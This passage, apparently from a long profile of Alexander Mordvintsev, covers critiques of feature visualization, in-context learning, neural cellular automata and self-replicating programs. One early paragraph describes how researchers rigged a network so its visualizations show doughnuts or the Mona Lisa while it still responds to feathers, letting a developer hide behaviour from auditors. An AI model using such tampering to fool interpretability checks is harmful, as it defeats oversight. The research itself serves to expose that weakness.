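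Researchers at the same university, Tübingen, then tested the claim that synthetic pictures reveal causes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants saw two copies of an image, each with a patch covering a different place, and judged which copy activated a unit more. Synthetic pictures helped little more than no pictures, and about as much as natural examples. This is a more serious problem for the 2017 article, because revealing causes was supposed to be the advantage of optimisation.

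### Can the pictures mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations depict almost anything. They took a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations, which is easy because visualizations start as noise. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response to feathers. Otherwise it passes on the response of a unit that detects doughnuts. The visualization then shows doughnuts, although the altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs.

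When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. An outside auditor who relied on such pictures could therefore miss what a company wanted to hide.

Nobody had tampered with the networks Mordvintsev studied, so the researchers' test of an unaltered GoogLeNet is more relevant to his work. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as cat photographs do. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those of cat photographs as the activations of photographs from unrelated categories were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers tested only visualizations of the final categories, for which the correct answer is known, so the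 result is not direct evidence about the pictures of middle-layer channels that fill the 2017 article.

They also proved that the images that activate a unit most and least cannot, in general, determine how it responds to other images. For example, one unit could output $x$ and another $x^{10}$, where the input $x$ is a number between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but for an input of 0.5 the first outputs 0.5 and the second about 0.001. The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every function of a given kind. Visualizations could still be informative about the functions that training produces, and Borowski's participants did perform better than chance with them.

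Olah, Mordvintsev and their co-authors had defended the approach in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* before any of these critiques appeared. They had avoided using a second network to make the pictures realistic, so whatever appeared in a picture was there because it activated the neuron. They had also checked neurons against a range of real examples, and argued that a feature could be worth treating as a detector even if it was imperfect. These are good reasons to use the pictures as a source of ideas. But the later experiments showed that a pattern that activates a neuron in an artificial picture may not be what activates it in photographs.

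The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend it for exploration, alongside real examples. Mordvintsev also admitted to Bailey in January 2019, before the first of these experiments, that three years of research had not brought him understanding.

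### Where the method stands now

Researchers still use the basic method. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same gradient steps to individual neurons and channels. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies them to a model that predicts brain responses, and obtains face-like images for a brain region associated with faces. However, the image with the highest activation was not the most recognisable face, and the paper warns that images with such high activation may exploit quirks of the model. Noise is also still an unsolved problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed remedies may bias the images, and proposes a new way to keep them natural.

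Researchers now commonly use real images to label features. Partly because some units are polysemantic, many researchers have moved from studying single neurons to using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that even the photographs that most activate such a feature are often uninformative, because the feature may respond to only one small patch. The paper therefore shows the patches instead. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing practice of giving the top photographs to a language model to explain the feature in words. Olah, Mordvintsev and their co-authors had warned in 2018 that words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that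 respond to slightly different ears.

### An algorithm inside a Transformer

Mordvintsev later worked on explaining networks in a different way, by identifying the calculations they perform. Transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models, can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights. Mordvintsev was the fifth of seven authors on *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which investigates how this in-context learning works.

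They gave small Transformers pairs of inputs and outputs, $(x_i, y_i)$, that followed a hidden linear rule $y = Wx$. The rule changed from task to task. The network then had to predict the output for a new input, $x_q$. A conventional program could start with $W = 0$ and take one gradient step to reduce its squared error on the $N$ examples. Its prediction would then be

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

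where $\eta$ is the step size. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct.

The formula has the same structure as self-attention, the central operation in a Transformer. Self-attention compares one item with the others and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. Here, each $y_i$ is weighted by the match between $x_i$ and $x_q$. The paper proves that one layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version, can perform exactly this gradient step.

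To test whether training makes a layer do this, the team trained such layers on random tasks and compared them with real gradient descent on 10,000 new ones. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, and after a simple rescaling the learned weights matched those in the proof. The predictions also agreed for inputs outside the training range, where both methods became less accurate together. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, but closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

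For these networks, the result provides a formula that predicts the output for inputs nobody has tried, which a visualization cannot guarantee. But it applies to small networks and simple regression problems without noise. Linear self-attention also leaves out the softmax, a step in standard Transformers that turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. The match was worse when the team put the softmax back. They suggested that large language models learn from their context by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

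## Neural cellular automata and his current research on artificial life

Many scientists wrote to Mordvintsev after DeepDream. One of them, Quanta Magazine reports, was Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. Levin considered living organisms as inscrutable as neural networks and wondered whether something like DeepDream might help make sense of them too. His email revived Mordvintsev's old interest in simulating nature, especially with cellular automata.

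The two worked with Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson, both researchers at Google. Their 2020 paper, *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, presented a grid that grows from a single cell into a chosen picture, such as a green lizard, and can repair itself when someone erases part of it. They offered it as a model of morphogenesis, the process by which an organism takes shape. Each half of an early mammalian embryo cut in two can become a complete animal, and salamanders regrow whole limbs. Biologists know many of the genes involved, but the team wrote that the field still lacked an algorithm sufficient for cells to build or remodel a complex organ.

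### Starting from the pattern instead of the rule

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. People choose a starting arrangement, run the rule and see what happens. Some arrangements stay the same, some pulse, and small ones called gliders travel across the grid.

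Mordvintsev wanted to start with the result and find the rule that produces it. He told Quanta Magazine that this was like designing a brick that would build a cathedral if you shook enough copies together for long enough. There are far too many rules to try one by one. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) point out in *A New Kind of Network?* that even a grid as simple as Conway's has 2⁵¹² possible rules. A cell and its eight neighbours can be alive or dead in 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, and a rule must give an outcome for each.

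Gradient descent avoids this search, but it works only if slight changes to the rule produce slight changes in the result. In the Game of Life, a slight change either does nothing or flips a cell from dead to alive. The team therefore let cells take continuous values and used a small neural network as the rule. Bert Chan at Google's Tokyo lab and others had developed the continuous-value approach in the mid-2010s.

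### One update, step by step

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four are visible: red, green, blue and alpha (opacity). The other 12 are hidden and have no fixed meaning. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that without hidden variables "it just doesn't work". They are presumably needed so that two cells of the same green, one in the lizard's back and one in its tail, can behave differently.

An update begins with perception. For each of the 16 numbers, the program records the cell's own value and estimates how that value changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the neighbourhood. It makes the left-to-right estimate with a fixed filter:

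$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If a hidden number is 0 in the three cells on the left and 0.5 in the three on the right, the filter gives 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. Three readings of each of the 16 numbers give 48 inputs.

A small network turns these 48 inputs into 16 outputs, which are amounts to add to the cell's current numbers:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + m \, f(p_t)$$

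Here $s_t$ is the cell's state, $p_t$ its 48 inputs and $f$ the network. The factor $m$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so about half the cells change at each step. Mordvintsev found that patterns looked "very unnatural" when all cells changed at once. *Self-Organising Textures* (2021), a later article on the method, explains that simultaneous updates would also require a clock shared by every cell.

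The last step tests whether each cell is alive. According to Spitznagel and Keuper, the program resets all 16 of a cell's numbers to zero unless alpha exceeds 0.1 both before and after the update. The original model also takes the neighbours into account, according to *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020). This matters for growth because an empty cell next to a live one must be able to fill in.

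Quanta Magazine gives the size of the network as 8,000 parameters. The layer sizes listed in online notes on the paper show where they come from:

| Connection | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 48 inputs to 128 hidden units | 48 × 128 | 6,144 |
| 128 hidden units to 16 outputs | 128 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Total | | 8,192 |

Every cell uses the same 8,192 weights, so a larger grid doesn't need more. According to simulations by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, a neural network that directly translates the Game of Life would need only 25 parameters. But networks usually need more capacity to learn a task than to perform it, and growing a lizard is harder than applying Conway's rule.

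No cell has access to the whole image. Information travels at most one cell per step, so a change at the lizard's nose takes at least 40 steps to affect a cell 40 places away.

### Growing, persisting and regenerating

To train the network, the program places one live cell on an empty grid and applies the rule for dozens of steps or more. It then compares the visible numbers with the target picture and backpropagates the error through every step to the weights.

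In the first experiment, the networks learned to grow the picture, but many couldn't maintain it. When the team let them run longer, some patterns exploded and others decayed, though a few were almost stable. The training measured the picture only at the end of each run, so it didn't penalize networks that ruined the picture afterwards.

For the second experiment, the team saved the grid at the end of a run in a pool and used it as the starting point for a later run with the same target. The network now had to maintain a finished lizard as well as grow a new one. This approximated much longer runs without the need to backpropagate through all their steps. Many of these networks could also regrow some missing parts, although nobody had trained them to.

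In the third experiment, the program damaged some of the saved patterns before using them again, and the resulting networks regenerated much better, particularly in the central area. Training could also produce odd solutions. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that one network couldn't make the eyes stable enough, so they proliferated, "like, you had three eyes".

Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, attributes part of this robustness to the random updates, which force the network to cope with disruption from the start. In 2024, Risi, Levin and the physicist Ben Hartl tested how noise affects learning by giving a neural cellular automaton a memory that could store the target pixel by pixel. Training relied on this memory when there was no noise, but on the network when noise was added. The network trained with noise then learned new targets much faster because it had acquired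 reusable skills such as drawing lines.

### Digits, textures and medical images

The same method can train cells to classify a shape. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, cells arranged as a handwritten digit exchange signals with their neighbours until, ideally, they all show the colour for that digit. The best version, with fewer than 25,000 parameters, had 95.3 percent of cells correct after 200 steps, and all the cells agreed in 88 percent of digits.

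*Self-Organising Textures* trained cells to produce patterns such as bubbles or woven threads. It used a fixed vision network to compare the result with an example, much as Mordvintsev had done in his earlier work on feature visualization. The bubbles kept moving after training, and when two came too close, one collapsed. In *μNCA*, Mordvintsev and Niklasson (2021) then cut the texture model to a few hundred parameters, and to 68 in the smallest version.

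Small models are useful where memory is scarce. In *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026) found 396 relevant papers. The number has risen steadily since 2020, and the focus has shifted towards medical imaging. They report that such models are often about as accurate as much larger ones. Training is still slow and takes a lot of memory, because the program has to keep track of every step of a run.

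### Two objections

Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who has studied evolution in computers and in nature, objects that evolution has no target, whereas Mordvintsev's program compares every attempt with a picture of the finished lizard. Lessons from neural cellular automata may therefore not apply to nature.

This is a strong objection to treating the training as a model of evolution. It is weaker against what the team proposed, which was the grown lizard as a model of development, because the embryos of a species reliably reach much the same form. But reaching a similar form doesn't show that real cells follow a similar rule. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas concedes that cells "don't literally have neural nets inside them" and presents the model as a general way to represent what cells might do.

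Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute raised a different difficulty, that of programming such a system. Programming languages give people useful abstractions for ordinary computers, she told Quanta Magazine, but "we don't really know how to do that" for massively parallel ones. She had worked on the problem in the 1990s, when she and two colleagues evolved cellular automata that could determine whether most cells in a grid were alive, although each cell had access only to its neighbours.

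Training gets around part of Mitchell's problem, because nobody has to write the rule. It has also worked for tasks with exact answers. Gabriel Béna of Imperial College London and colleagues, for example, trained a neural cellular automaton to multiply matrices. Yet the engineer ends up with thousands of weights and no obvious way to read or reuse them. *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2026), which Mordvintsev co-authored, calls for better ways to interpret what these systems have learned. He had faced much the same problem with image classifiers in 2015.

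### Learning with logic gates

One possible answer is to replace the weights with logic gates, the basic components of digital circuits. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, with Mordvintsev as last author, did this in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), building on earlier work by Felix Petersen and others.

A gate takes two bits and returns one. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. There are 16 possible gates of this kind. They have the same problem as the Game of Life: the output jumps between 0 and 1, so there is no useful gradient. During training, the program therefore allows values in between and replaces each gate with a smooth formula:

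$$\text{AND} = ab \qquad \text{OR} = a + b - ab$$

These formulas give the same outputs as the ordinary gates when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. Each position in the circuit starts as a mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts their proportions while the wiring stays fixed.

For example, suppose a mixture of two gates, 60 percent AND and 40 percent OR, receives inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. AND gives 0.18 and OR gives 0.92, so the output is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.476. If the correct answer is 1, the gradient shifts the mixture toward OR, and an even mixture would raise the output to 0.55. After training, the program keeps only the most probable gate at each position, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

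The team first tried to recover Conway's rule. They trained the circuit on all 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours, and it learned every one. Gliders and other familiar patterns then appeared on a larger grid. Because the training had covered every possible case, this tested whether gradient descent could find an exact circuit, not whether the circuit could handle new cases.

The final circuit used 336 active gates out of 3,199. That is a lot for a rule that can be stated in two sentences, so a circuit of logic gates isn't automatically easy to understand.

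In a second experiment, the team trained cells to turn a random grid into a checkerboard in 20 steps, and checked only the final picture. The result was easier to read than the first, with only five gates left after the team removed those that had no effect on the output. The same five gates also produced a checkerboard on a grid four times larger, given four times as many steps, and repaired it after damage. The team then trained circuits to grow the outline of a lizard and a pattern in several colours.

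### Programs that copy themselves

All these systems have a target. *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues including Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Randazzo, removes the target to investigate whether programs that copy themselves can arise from random ones without any reward for copying.

Mordvintsev and his colleagues filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs use a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. The variant has ten instructions, while a byte has 256 possible values, so a random program contains 64 × 10/256 = 2.5 instructions on average, and the other bytes do nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited time and separated them again. Instructions and data share the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself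 or its partner.

Self-replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. One was a loop that copied itself into the neighbouring program one byte at a time. The copy was backwards, but it still worked because the code read the same in both directions.

To detect such takeovers automatically, the team subtracted the soup's compressed size, in bits per byte, from its entropy, a measure of how varied its individual bytes are. Both are about 8 bits per byte in a random soup, so the difference is near zero. Suppose copies of one program take over, and it uses 16 different byte values equally often. The entropy falls to 4 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference rises to about 4.

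Replicators also appeared without random mutations, and the team concluded that they arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. They emerged in other languages too, including the instruction set of the Z80, the processor in some of Mordvintsev's childhood computers. They did not appear in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest handwritten replicator is much longer than in the other languages.

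The role of chance is still under discussion. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for raising the issue that randomness quickly finds self-replicators. If random changes alone can do this, self-modification may explain less of their emergence.

The soup avoids Stanley's objection, since nobody specified what should evolve. But it only partly resembles the history of life, which went on to produce ever more complex organisms. In the Le Random conversation, Mordvintsev told Karl Sims that artificial life simulations usually stop becoming more complex at some point, and asked what was missing. Sims suggested that computing power had been one limit, and that the choice of language for evolution to work with now mattered more.

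### Current projects

Mordvintsev works in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team in Zurich, part of a research organisation that Agüera y Arcas founded. In November 2025 he told Sims that he was "trying to manage a little group" and that the group had spent a couple of years evolving short programs in obscure languages. On his website, Mordvintsev describes his current subject as "the foundations of computation in technology and life".

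One of the projects listed there, Growing Graphs, replaces the fixed grid with a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links. A graph-rewriting automaton repeatedly replaces small parts of the graph according to a rule, so the cells create the space they occupy as they divide. A simple rule might replace a node that has three links with a triangle of three nodes, each of which takes over one link. Applying this rule once to every node of a ten-node graph would produce 30 nodes.

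Mordvintsev used the idea in *Dark Field Flora* (2025), an interactive artwork that starts from ten nodes and grows forms resembling trees and plankton. Some of these forms have to keep adapting to random mutations. Kate Vass Galerie included him in *Emergence*, its 2026 exhibition in Zurich.

He has also designed a chip that generates a video signal showing scrolling cellular automata, and published a simulator for its individual gates. Computers built this way could save energy, because long-range connections use a lot of power and each cell needs links only to its neighbours. Agüera y Arcas, who heads the organisation doing the research, predicted to Quanta Magazine that such a machine would be "vastly more efficient". Mitchell's question of how to program it would remain.

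Mordvintsev himself hopes that computing can make use of noise. In an August 2026 interview with Vass, *Can computation become conscious?*, he said the biggest drawback of the Game of Life was its fragility, because flipping one pixel can destroy a large structure. He said digital technology is built to overcome noise, and that using noise as nature does "could be the next big frontier in computing". The logic-gate experiments offer modest support for this idea. Circuits that the team trained with random update times made fewer errors after damage than circuits trained with a shared clock, though tolerating noise is only the first step towards using it.

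He hopes people will eventually be able to make complex things from whatever materials are nearby, as trees build themselves from air and soil. He compared artificial life today to NeurIPS twenty years ago, "when no one cared". NeurIPS is now a leading machine learning conference.

### General intelligence and consciousness

When Sims told Le Random that he doubted artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, Mordvintsev went further, saying that humans don't possess general intelligence, "so the whole AGI is a myth". He did not elaborate. The argument works if "general" means able to solve any problem. But many people use "AGI" for a system that can do most of what humans can, and human limitations don't make that impossible.

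He told Vass that he used to avoid philosophical debates about consciousness, but that his practical work had recently begun to raise such questions every day. He described his thinking as largely second-hand and named Levin, Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as influences. In his account, what matters is how well a system can model and predict the world. A sufficiently capable model has to include the system itself and the fact that others are modelling it.

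He then said that, from a practical perspective, AIs will "become" conscious (the quotation marks are in the published interview) "once people start recognising them as such". He thinks he has a real chance of seeing this in his lifetime. The two ideas could give different answers, since people might recognise a system that has no model of itself as conscious, or refuse to recognise one that has. He did not say which idea should decide such cases. Neither interview covers AI risk or governance.
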